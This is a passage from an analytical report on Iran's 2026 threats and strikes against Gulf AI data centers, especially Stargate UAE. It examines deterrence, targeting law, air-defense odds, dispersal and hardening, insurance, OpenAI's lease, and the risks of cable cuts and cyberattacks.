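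The July fighting provides better evidence. On 17 July, Iran's Energy Ministry acknowledged "attacks on power infrastructure" for the first time in that campaign, without specifying what kind, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *US strikes bridges and collapses a tower at a key port* (2026). The same day, Kuwait said Iran had badly damaged one of its power and desalination plants. Two days later, Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site* (2026) reported Iran's protest that the US had attacked the unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. Satellite images of the site showed mostly dirt, according to Gambrell and Metz's *Iran claims U.S. hit its nuclear site* (2026).

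On 22 July Trump vowed to destroy a bridge or a power plant every time Iran shot at a ship in the strait. Iran's joint command answered that it would then attack oil, gas, electricity and economic facilities across the region, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Press TV's *Attacks on Iran’s power plants will cut electricity to US allies* (2026) reports an IRGC commander's warning of blackouts in countries allied with the United States. Both sides still treated attacks on power plants as a future possibility. By then American forces had probably hit power lines, substations and a building site, but few or no working power stations. Around the start of September, Iran's grid company reported new strikes on the network in Hormozgan province, according to PBS.

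Iran's threat looks like a bluff if it covered any damage to the country's power infrastructure, because the United States caused such damage repeatedly and Iran did not attack the Stargate UAE campus. But if the threat covered only attacks on working power stations, its condition may never have been met, and sparing the campus was consistent with it.

Iran came closest to carrying out the threat on 21 July, when it responded to the strike on Darkhovin by hitting a data center in Bahrain that Amazon's customers had already left. It may have spared the Stargate campus because destroying it would have ended its value as leverage. It may also have doubted that its missiles would get through, or feared how the UAE would respond. No public evidence shows which of these reasons mattered.

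The evidence that Iran deterred the United States is no better. Trump had postponed his first deadline eleven days before the video, so the threat to the campus cannot explain that delay. He also had other reasons to spare the power plants. Ceasefire talks were under way, and American experts in international law had said in April that such attacks might be war crimes. In July, American forces struck the power network anyway. At most, Iran's threat might have helped to protect the power plants themselves.

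Even without a strike, the threat may have done damage by making the region look dangerous to build in. According to Responsible Statecraft, the British developer Pure DC paused decisions on expanding its Abu Dhabi data center because of the conflict, while the investor Brookfield kept to its $20 billion AI partnership in Qatar. In September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) reported that the UAE was quietly revising the campus itself. The strikes on Amazon would probably have caused some of this even without the threat video.

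### The warnings of October and November

In October Iran widened the threat. Mohsen Rezaei, a former IRGC commander who heads the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would attack "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting broke out again (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). Russian state media also quoted him as saying that valuable American assets in the UAE were not yet on Iran's target list (Verpeta, *Иран пригрозил уничтожить IT-объекты США в регионе при возобновлении ударов*, 2026). That is odd after the April video and two strikes on Amazon's Emirati sites. Rezaei may have meant other assets, or may have wanted Washington to think that it still had something to lose.

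At the end of November he repeated the threat to CNN, this time against data centers that American companies were still building. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, as quoted in Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026). He predicted a financial crisis worse than 1929, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). That is very hard to believe, because the whole of Stargate UAE would cost about 5 percent of the more than $600 billion that analysts at TD Cowen expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. An attack could still reduce the value of the stock market by more than the buildings are worth. CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* noted that nobody had reported an attack connected with the warning.

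| Date in 2026 | Iran would act if | What it threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Assassinations continued | The companies on its list |
| 3 April | The United States bombed power plants | Israeli power and technology sites, and regional companies with American shareholders; the video showed Stargate UAE |
| 22 July | The United States attacked power plants or bridges | Oil, gas, electricity and economic facilities across the region |
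| October | Intense fighting resumed | Cables, data centers and AI facilities |
| November | Trump resumed the war | Data centers that American companies were building |

These shifting conditions weaken the threat because they leave out something Schelling thought every threat needs, an assurance that the other side can avoid the punishment by complying. Even if an American president spared every Iranian power plant, Iran could still attack the campus over an assassination. "Resuming the war" is also a poor red line because the two countries never quite stopped exchanging strikes, so only Iran can say when it has been crossed.

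### What the American military runs on commercial clouds

Iran justified its target list by claiming that these companies serve American and Israeli forces. That claim about the companies is largely true. Amazon and three competitors hold the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, and RUSI adds that Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military. Amazon also hosts the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data and finding targets. According to reports cited by Responsible Statecraft, the American military used Claude on Amazon's cloud for tasks including identifying targets during the campaign against Iran.

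None of this establishes what was running in the buildings that Iran hit. Amazon has data centers on several continents, and a contract with the company does not show which of them does the work. Cloud providers do not publish their customer lists or the locations of each customer's data. Responsible Statecraft writes that "the same cloud" handled Gulf banking and American targeting data, which is accurate if "cloud" means Amazon's worldwide business. The article also treats the damaged sites themselves as hosts of American intelligence work, but there is no public evidence that they were.

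### What the law of targeting requires

The law of targeting covers every strike in a war, regardless of which side had the right to start fighting. Its main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most states and lawyers regard its basic targeting rules as binding on everyone.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives, which are objects that make an "effective contribution to military action" through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A data center that an army runs for itself qualifies, but one that serves only banks and delivery apps does not, even if its owner has a Pentagon contract for work done elsewhere. The American military's Law of War Manual takes a broader view than most and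 counts some economic targets that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. Iran could try to apply that view to American companies. But Rezaei's promise that no American family's wealth would escape described harm to civilians, not a military advantage.

The attacker must also distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, which requires knowing what a building does. RUSI argues that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a large commercial data center, or how much. The IRGC weakened its case by saying that it had attacked in March to find out what role the sites played, because the law requires an attacker to check this before it fires.

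Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how to count lost data and interrupted services, but patients can die when a hospital loses its records. Cloud computing reduces the expected military advantage, because a military customer can often move its work elsewhere in minutes. Suppose the attacker estimates a 20 percent chance that a building is doing military work and a 10 percent chance that the work could not be moved in time. The expected advantage is then only 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1) of the advantage of being certain to stop that work, while the civilian outages are almost certain. The law contains no such formula, but a commander has to make roughly this judgment.

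Some military work is much harder to move. Large stores of data take time to copy, and in March the website Amazon's customers used to move their machines broke down along with the region. If advanced chips are scarce, destroying thousands of them could also deprive an army of computing capacity it can't find elsewhere. That argument is stronger for a big AI cluster than for an ordinary cloud region.

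Finally, the attacker must take precautions. It has to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and give effective advance warning where circumstances permit. A published list of 29 sites gives staff some notice but does not specify when to leave, and a warning does not make a civilian building a lawful target. For a data center, a warning precise enough to let a bank rescue its records would also let a military customer leave before the attack, which would leave little reason to attack. The defending side also has duties, including keeping military objectives apart from civilians as far as feasible.

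An unfinished campus has no workloads, so Iran could rely only on the campus's purpose, meaning its intended future use. Iran would need evidence that someone planned military work there. The cloud companies with access to the campus have Pentagon contracts, but that shows only that they could run such work in Abu Dhabi. The April video also suggests a different motive, because it made the threat conditional on American aircraft bombing Iranian power plants, which has no bearing on what the campus is for. Iran was threatening a reprisal, and the protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects even when the other side broke the law first.

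### Two views of the strikes on Amazon

RUSI reports that some commentators consider the March strikes unlawful. Its analysts are more cautious, but think that even military work at the sites would not necessarily have justified the harm to civilians. They also point out that American and Israeli attacks hit civilian infrastructure in Iran, including digital infrastructure, although one side's violations do not excuse the other's.

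Responsible Statecraft, which puts more of the blame on Washington, cites Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who had warned that data centers would attract attacks if they became hubs for military information. This convincingly explains why Iran chose Amazon, but it is much weaker as a legal defense, because evidence of what the company did somewhere doesn't establish what these buildings were used for.

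On the public evidence, the March strikes look unlawful, since Iran probably did not know of any military use and the outages affected civilians across the region. The July strikes did less harm to civilians because the customers had left, but their absence also makes it hard to see what military advantage the strikes offered.

### Separating military from civilian work

Separating military and commercial computing could weaken Iran's justification. The United States could keep military workloads in its own facilities, and cloud companies could promise Gulf governments that their commercial regions run none. An attacker could then no longer claim that any Amazon data center might be supporting strikes against it.

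The main drawback of separate military data centers is idle capacity. If an army needs 100 servers on its busiest day and 20 on an ordinary one, a separate site needs all 100, and 80 usually sit idle, while in a shared cloud other customers would use them. The military would also lose some of its ability to move work from a damaged site to any of hundreds of others, and its own data centers would be obvious and clearly lawful targets.

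Someone would also have to check the promise. American officials already have a live view of the jobs running on G42's clusters, so a host could ask for something similar on American-run ones. That would satisfy Responsible Statecraft's demand that partners know when their territory is supporting a war, but Washington would be reluctant to show a foreign government its military workloads, or even to confirm which data centers have none. Iran couldn't see the jobs itself and would have little reason to believe either government. And since it listed whole companies and kept firing at an empty data center, it might well attack a purely civilian one anyway.

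## How the UAE is redesigning its campus after the strikes

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI building plans soon after Iran's first missile and drone attacks, six people told Cornwell and colleagues at Reuters. By September, four of the six expected a network of data centers around the country to replace most of the planned single campus. The changes under discussion are all forms of deterrence by denial, so they would help regardless of how the United States responded to an attack.

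### The revised plan

The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. The rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably go to several other locations. Three sources told Reuters that the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Officials were also considering building some data centers underground. The ones holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in parts of the north and northeast.

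All of this comes from anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under "continuous review" to meet the security standards for critical infrastructure. G42's reply is compatible with the sources' account, because they also expected the first phase to go ahead.

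Construction has gone ahead. In early December Khazna, G42's data center company, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test their power, cooling and other systems before customers move in, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In June the first phase was still due to start operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, so any delay so far is small. Khazna was also mobilizing for the next phase.

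Other new sites are spreading Emirati compute around the country, but they are weak evidence that the government has adopted the new plan. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. That project was already more than a year late, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE* by the research group Epoch AI (2026), so Khazna must have chosen the site before the war. A separate Emirati company, Centix Global AI, plans a 200-megawatt campus in Al Ain, according to *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (MEED, 2026).

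### What Emirati air defenses stopped

For about the first ten days of the war, the UAE's Ministry of Defence published how many weapons it had detected and what happened to them. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026), an article for the defense publication Janes, gives the totals to 3 March. *UAE intercepts 16 ballistic missiles and 113 drones on Sunday* gives the drone totals to 8 March, and a second article by Binnie, also titled *Iran conflict 2026* (2026), gives the missile totals to 10 March.

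| Weapon | Total up to | Detected | Intercepted | Fell in the sea | Came down in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 March | 812 | 755 | – | 57 (7.0%) |
| Drones | 8 March | 1,422 | 1,342 | – | 80 (5.6%) |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 March | 186 | 172 | 13 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Ballistic missiles | 10 March | 262 | 241 | 19 | 2 (0.8%) |

Drones are slower and much cheaper than ballistic missiles, but they came down on Emirati territory about seven times as often. The defenders seem to have improved quickly, since 23 of 610 new drones (just under 4 percent) got through between 3 and 8 March. Iran may also have changed its targets or tactics.

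After 10 March the ministry reported only how many weapons it had "engaged", which does not show how many got through. By 4 May it had engaged 549 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,260 drones, and the attacks had killed 13 people and injured 227, according to the Emirati newspaper report *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (الإمارات اليوم, 2026). Those totals are not final, because Emirati crews were shooting down missiles and drones again on 12 July, according to Pavithran in *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*.

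Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute gives wider figures for the war up to 6 May in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). By his count, 150 of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones hit something. The other roughly 7,000 weapons did no direct damage, which matches the total that the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council gave in Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Soliman concludes from an interception rate of about 95 percent that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible".

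That conclusion is too optimistic, because a 95 percent interception rate protects a country much better than it protects one building under heavy attack. If each drone has an independent 95 percent chance of being shot down, the chance that none gets through is about 36 percent for 20 drones (0.95²⁰) and about 8 percent for 50. By 3 March the UAE had stopped 93 percent of the drones sent at it, but two of the 57 it didn't stop had knocked out most of an Amazon cloud region.

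The example exaggerates the danger in two ways. Many drones that get past the defenses miss their targets or come down in the desert. Fifty drones aimed at one data center would also be a very large attack by the standards of the spring, when Iran sent 117 at the whole country on 8 March.

Still, to have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50 drones, a defender would have to intercept 99.8 percent of them. A single layer of defense is unlikely to manage that, but two might. Suppose the national defenses stop 95 percent of the drones and a second set of weapons at the data center stops 95 percent of the rest. Only one drone in 400 then gets through, and the chance of stopping all 50 rises from 8 to 88 percent. If the weapons at the site stop only 70 percent of what reaches them, the chance is still 47 percent. This is the best argument for giving data centers their own air defenses, but it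 depends on the two layers failing for different reasons, and a drone that flies too low for one radar may also fly too low for the next.

### The price of an interception

Most public estimates put the cost of a Shahed-136, one of Iran's main attack drones, between $20,000 and $50,000. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. If the UAE had fired one Patriot interceptor at each of the 2,260 drones it engaged by early May, it would have spent about $9 billion. That is more than the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost, including chips.

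Each of the two finished buildings will be worth about $3.8 billion once it is full, so firing a $4 million interceptor at a drone that would otherwise destroy one is clearly worthwhile. The greater difficulty is that the UAE may run out of interceptors. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, for all its customers, and crews often fire two at each ballistic missile. The UAE can divide interceptions among its Patriot, THAAD and South Korean M-SAM II systems, but it would be foolish to use many of these missiles on drones.

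Guns, small missiles and jammers are cheaper ways to stop drones. A jammer blocks the satellite or radio signals that a weapon uses to navigate, and it needs no ammunition. It does little against a weapon that can navigate without those signals, and it can interfere with nearby airliners and phones, which is a serious drawback close to a large city.

Iran can see air defenses at a data center, so the defenses may deter an attack as well as stop one if they lower Iran's estimate of p, the chance of success in the earlier inequality. But Iran can respond by sending more drones. At $35,000 each, another 50 would cost less than half as much as one Patriot interceptor.

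### Spreading capacity over more sites

Building at several sites reduces G, the attacker's gain from a successful strike. If the UAE divides its 5 gigawatts equally among the sites and an attacker stops all work at two of them, the UAE loses the use of those two sites' share of the capacity.

| Number of sites | Share of capacity lost to two hits | Capacity lost (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 5 |
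| 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 20% | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.5 |

These figures overstate the advantage of separate sites over a single campus. A 5-gigawatt campus would have 50 buildings at 100 megawatts each, and a drone that hit one would not necessarily stop the other 49. The danger on a campus comes from what the buildings share, such as the power supply. Separate sites can also depend too heavily on shared systems, as Amazon's zones in the UAE did with their storage software.

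Dispersal also makes air defense harder. With 40 interceptors at one campus, the UAE could fire at 40 drones. If it divided them evenly among ten sites, each site would have four, so if Iran sent ten drones at one site, the UAE could fire at only four of them. The government would have to buy more interceptors, rely on national defenses, or leave some sites without their own protection and accept that it might lose one. Each site also needs its own grid connection, cooling, guards and staff.

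If Iran mainly wants to frighten investors, dispersing computing capacity may not much reduce what it gains from an attack (G), because a burning data center makes the news even if it holds only 5 percent of the country's capacity. In July, Iran fired repeatedly at Bahraini data centers that customers had already left, so it evidently saw some value in the damage itself.

Some kinds of computing work suffer more than others from being spread across sites. Running a finished model is easy to distribute. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so sending a request to a site 100 kilometers farther away adds about one millisecond to the round trip, which no user would notice.

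Training is much harder to split across sites. The chips all work on the same model, and after each step they have to combine their results before starting the next. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, produces an update of about 2 terabytes. A very fast link of 10 terabits per second would take 1.6 seconds to send that between sites. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing, waiting for the link adds 16 percent to the training time. Engineers can reduce the delay by sending part of the update while the chips are still working, or by combining results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. But a training run that depends on several sites can stall if an attacker damages any one of them or the cable between them.

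The revised plan therefore suits running models better than training the largest ones. This may be an acceptable loss for the UAE. According to Cornwell and colleagues, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE is meant to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. That work mostly involves running models rather than training them.

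### Building underground, thicker walls and spare power

The protection a roof gives depends on the weapon that hits it. Binnie reported that posters displayed by the Emirati ministry in March listed a 50-kilogram warhead for the Shahed-136 drone and a 640-kilogram warhead for the Qiam ballistic missile. Concrete that keeps out the drone may give no protection against the missile. But drones were much more likely to get through, so protection against drones alone would be worth having.

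Rock or earth overhead can protect the chips from much heavier weapons, but a data center can't put everything it needs underground. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a 100-megawatt data center must get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat however deep it is. Some of the cooling equipment has to reach outside air or water, and power has to come in. An attacker could still interrupt an underground data center, but the owner would keep its chips and could restart after repairing the cooling, instead of waiting for new chips and permission to import them.

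Putting military data inside a mountain would also separate it from civilian work, and the most clearly lawful target would be the hardest to damage.

The cost of these changes is unclear. For new buildings, a stronger shell may be affordable because chips and other equipment make up most of the cost of an AI data center. If the shell accounted for 10 percent of the total and strengthening it doubled its price, the total would rise by 10 percent, or $3.8 billion on the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the full 1 gigawatt. Digging takes longer than pouring concrete, and a year's delay matters a lot because chips lose value quickly. Khazna can also strengthen the two buildings it has already finished, but adding protection later is usually harder than designing it in from the start.

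Backup power is difficult to provide at this scale. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Running 1 gigawatt on diesel generators for a day would take roughly 6 million liters of fuel, or about 150 road tankers. An operator would probably back up only the work that cannot wait, such as government services. Firefighters may also have to switch the generators off, as they did at the first Amazon site that Iran hit.

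### Who pays for the defenses, and who operates them

Soliman describes two ways to defend the data centers against air attack, which Gulf states could combine. One is to put dedicated weapons around each cluster. The other is to protect data centers through the national air defense system, like hospitals and power grids. Soliman thinks the national approach could cost more, because defending a country is harder than defending a single site. That comparison ignores that the UAE has to defend its cities anyway, so the relevant cost is what it would add for the data centers. Putting weapons around a data center also gives Iran a reason to attack a nearby desalination plant instead.

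Emirati forces would almost certainly operate any air defenses, whoever pays for them. A company can buy cameras, guards and concrete, but no government would want a cloud provider firing missiles into airspace full of airliners. G42 could pay for the weapons at its own sites, although its money is not very separate from the state's, because the national security adviser controls the company. American tenants might then cover part of the cost through their rent. Soliman argues that builders should include security in the price from the start so that nobody expects someone else to absorb it.

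Foreign forces can help with defense, at least for a while. Britain sent its Rapid Sentry air defense system to Kuwait in March (Barton, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). Two people confirmed to Cornwell and colleagues that the Emirati campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base. American crews at the base helped defend Abu Dhabi in 2022, so being nearby may give the campus some protection, but it also adds danger because Iran has attacked the base during this war. The United States can also move its batteries elsewhere, as it did from Saudi Arabia in 2021, so a campus that will operate for decades needs defenses that the host controls.

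### Insurance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. The owner of a Gulf data center must therefore buy separate cover or carry the risk itself.

Insurers start with the expected loss when they set a premium. If an insurer believes there is a 1 percent chance each year that an attack will destroy a cluster worth $37.9 billion, it needs $379 million a year before adding its own costs and profit. A 1-gigawatt cluster running constantly uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so that premium is equivalent to paying 4.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour. The Gulf's main attraction is cheap electricity, and even this small risk could cancel much of the saving. If dispersal and better construction mean that an attack destroys only a fifth of the cluster, the added cost falls to 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. These measures could therefore be good value even if they don't deter any attacks.

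Insurers also limit how much they could lose in a single event. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the whole 5-gigawatt project would cost about $190 billion. Dividing it among sites reduces how much one missile can destroy, but a war threatens every site in the country at once, so an insurer cannot treat them as unrelated risks. The Emirati state may have to insure much of the project itself. It already bears the loss on whatever share of the buildings and chips it has paid for if nobody else covers them.

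### OpenAI's lease and other commitments

Emirati and American officials had boasted that OpenAI would be the campus's first tenant and eventually take 20 percent of it, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE. In mid-September OpenAI had still not signed a lease, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, which wrote that the deal "now appears to be stalled". The Russian agency ПРАЙМ went further and reported in the headline of *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (ПРАЙМ, 2026) that OpenAI had suspended its plans, but it cited only the Journal. OpenAI did not comment on the lease. A few days earlier it had told Reuters that it was making good progress on infrastructure in the UAE.

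The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, but a company might also delay signing because it wanted a lower rent or the building wasn't ready.

OpenAI has not withdrawn from the UAE. On 2 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements on government, investment and energy, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). One project helps officials check permit applications against the rules and runs on chips inside the country. OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. Gulf funds were also discussing investing in a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI financing round, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

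Agreements to sell software expose OpenAI to much less risk than a lease. If Iran destroyed the data center running the model that checks food import permits, OpenAI could run it elsewhere, provided the government let the data leave the country. A long lease might require OpenAI to keep paying for a building it could not safely use. The financing talks also give OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi, whatever it thinks of the campus.

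Among other companies, Brookfield kept to its plans in Qatar, while Pure DC paused decisions in Abu Dhabi. A speaker at a June forum said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Soliman found that the large American cloud companies were mostly silent in May and that some were waiting to see how the war went. Industry sources told him that projects could speed up again once the outlook was clearer.

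### Have the Gulf's plans survived?

Soliman argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors doubt the Gulf, because the region still has the money, energy and location that attracted data centers. He says state investors can wait decades for a return and will not pull out because one drone gets through. He adds that countries under threat often invest more in industries they consider strategic. South Korea built up heavy industry after the United States announced a partial troop withdrawal, Ukraine expanded its defense industry under Russian bombardment, and Taiwan became the center of advanced chipmaking despite decades of Chinese threats.

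The comparisons are weaker than they look. War makes a country's own weapons factories more useful to it, which helps to explain the Korean and Ukrainian cases, but it does not do the same for a data center that serves foreign customers. Taiwan's chip factories do serve foreigners, but China has not bombed them, and they are hard to replace. An AI company that avoids Abu Dhabi can rent chips in Texas or Norway if any are available.

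Soliman's argument about location has a similar problem. He writes that a round trip between the Gulf and users in South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. That difference matters for a voice assistant or a game, but much less for a chatbot or a coding agent that takes several seconds or minutes to produce an answer. Models can run far enough from their users for the UAE to spread out its sites, which also means that many customers could use data centers in other countries instead.

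The opposing view is that investment will continue but cost more. The Journal described the strikes as adding "a huge new risk" for American companies considering projects that cost tens of billions of dollars. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official at the Middle East Institute, told Cornwell and colleagues that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. He called changes to harden infrastructure "vitally necessary".

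Soliman accepts much of this. He recommends spreading out sites, adding spare power and cooling, and building in physical protection, and he acknowledges that projects will not go ahead if security makes them unprofitable. He disagrees with the pessimists mainly about how large the extra cost will be and who will pay it. He wrote in May, during a truce, before Iran fired cruise and ballistic missiles at Amazon's Bahraini sites and the reports of the redesign and the unsigned lease appeared. He also warned that attacks on Gulf power plants would create a much more serious risk, and in July Kuwait reported serious damage to one of its plants.

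The evidence since then supports Soliman on construction and the pessimists on price. Khazna finished its buildings in the middle of the war, and other Emirati projects are moving forward. But if the risk seemed unchanged, the UAE would have no reason to consider putting data centers inside mountains, and a tenant would have less reason to leave a lease unsigned. The higher cost seems to be falling mainly on the Emirati state, which can afford to build for customers who have not yet committed. Epoch AI projects that all of Stargate UAE will be operating by January 2028, but its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war. American companies can wait until January 2028 to decide how much of their own money and equipment to put there, and the United States will have less reason to defend the UAE if they have less at stake in it.

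## Cyberattacks and cable cuts, and proposals for a declared American response

Thicker roofs and interceptors will not keep hackers out of the Emirati campus or protect the undersea cables that connect it to users abroad. Hackers and saboteurs can also act in peacetime, when a missile strike might start a war, and their victims may never prove who was responsible.

### Shamoon, 2012

On 15 August 2012, while many Saudi Aramco employees were at home for a religious holiday, a program later named Shamoon began erasing the company's office computers. Shamoon was a wiper, malicious software that destroys data instead of stealing it or holding it for ransom. It had already spread through Aramco's network and was timed to start then. It overwrote files with part of a picture of a burning American flag, then damaged the part of each disk that a computer needs to start. About 30,000 machines stopped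 working. Oil production continued because the wells and plants ran on separate networks, and within two weeks Aramco announced that it had restored its main internal network.

A previously unknown group, the Cutting Sword of Justice, claimed the attack. American officials blamed Iran, but only anonymously. In a speech that October, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said Shamoon was probably the most destructive cyberattack on a business so far and warned that the United States could find such attackers, but he did not directly accuse Iran of the attack. In December the Saudi Interior Ministry said the attackers had worked from several countries on four continents, but did not name the countries. The clearest official attribution became public only in 2015, when The Intercept published a leaked document in which the National Security Agency treated the attack as Iran's.

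Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States publicly retaliated, and new versions of Shamoon hit Saudi organizations in late 2016 and early 2017. The leaked document also suggests that Iran was retaliating, since it notes that Iran had learned from a similar attack on its own oil industry a few months earlier. If so, Aramco was attacked for something other countries had done to Iran, as the Gulf hosts were in 2026.

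### Cable cuts in the Red Sea, 2024 and 2025

The seventeen undersea cables that pass through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2024, damage to four cables there disrupted roughly a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. Yemen's government had warned that the Houthis might attack cables, and many people suspected them, but the Houthis denied it. American officials thought the most likely cause was the anchor of the Rubymar, a cargo ship that drifted for days after a Houthi missile hit it and its crew left. If so, the Houthis caused the damage without aiming at the cables, and may not have known they were there.

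In September 2025 several more cables failed near Jeddah. Internet service slowed in the UAE and South Asia, and Microsoft warned cloud customers of delays on traffic through the Middle East. A minister in Yemen's government again blamed the Houthis, while the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, thought a commercial ship had probably dragged its anchor. Cables suffer roughly 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, mostly from accidents involving fishing gear and anchors, so an attacker using an ordinary ship can expect investigators to suspect an accident first.

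A cable cut harms some AI work much more than other work. Training within one campus can continue because the chips communicate over local links, but users abroad may get slower answers or none, depending on how many other routes remain. The war has put several of those routes at risk at the same time, since some Gulf cables run through the Strait of Hormuz. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network firm Kentik, said in remarks quoted by Fortune that closing both passages at once would be "a globally disruptive event" and that he knew of no time it had happened. Iran's October threat against the region's data centers also covered cables.

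### Cyber operations against the UAE in 2026

Daily attempts to attack Emirati computer systems rose from about 200,000 to as many as 700,000 during the war, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, head of the country's Cyber Security Council, counted 640,000 on a single day in September. He blamed many of the attacks on Iran's Revolutionary Guards in The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026). In November, he said Iran had used wiper malware to erase Emirati systems and cause as much disruption as possible (Al Shouk, 2026, *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict*).

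Totals like these usually include automated probes that a competent defender blocks without noticing, so they are a poor measure of damage. But with so many attempts, a defender cannot rely on stopping them all. At 640,000 attempts a day, the UAE would face about 234 million a year. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 21 percent.

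The council has mostly reported successful defenses. It said it had thwarted a wave of attacks on banks and other financial firms around the end of June. In August it said it had contained attacks on aviation, energy and education before they interrupted any vital service, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE Says it Thwarted Cyber Attacks Targeting Energy, Aviation Sectors* (2026).

The largest claim of damage comes from the attackers, a group called Handala, which said on 12 April that it had destroyed 6 petabytes of data at Dubai's courts, land department and transport authority, and copied another 149 terabytes. IntelliNews' *Iran-linked hackers claim major cyberattack on Dubai government infrastructure* (2026) quotes the group's explanation that the UAE had betrayed the "Resistance Axis", Iran's network of allies. The FBI and the Justice Department have concluded that Iran's intelligence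 ministry runs Handala, according to Hive Pro's *Handala Claims Destructive Wiper Attack on GCC Nation's Critical Infrastructure*. There is some reason to doubt Handala's figures. Copying 149 terabytes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about two weeks without a pause, so the hackers either had a much faster connection, stayed unnoticed for a long time, or exaggerated.

These were attacks on Emirati institutions. The known failures of Gulf cloud regions in 2026 came from drones and missiles. A cyberattack on a bank or ministry may harm customers even if the data center that hosts its systems keeps running.

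### Why these attacks are harder to deter abroad

Attributing an attack often takes longer than repairing the damage. American agencies can often identify the hackers behind a major operation, but proving it in public may expose how they know. Aramco had restored its network before any government openly named a culprit. A president who wants to respond months later has to explain why damage that engineers have already repaired justifies a new confrontation.

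When a data center is abroad, someone else also holds much of the evidence. In an alert about wipers, the UAE Cyber Security Council tells victims to isolate infected machines without abruptly switching them off, because a sudden shutdown can destroy traces of the intruder. Victims should then hire an investigator the council has approved and send the council a report. This advice is sensible, but it means the Emirati government may receive the findings before Washington does. An American cloud company would have its own records, though it might not want customers to read about a break-in. The host government may also prefer silence, as Bahrain did after the July missiles.

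The damage may also be too small for a military response. Hackers can shut a site down without killing anyone or damaging any chips, and such an outage may not count as an armed attack under international law. States can also respond with sanctions, indictments or cyber operations of their own, but these usually harm the attacker less than military force would.

It may be unclear which government should respond to a cyberattack. If hackers break into the cooling system of an Emirati data center through a European contractor and shut down American chips, the UAE, the United States and the contractor's home country all have reasons to investigate. But each also has a reason to let another take the risk of responding.

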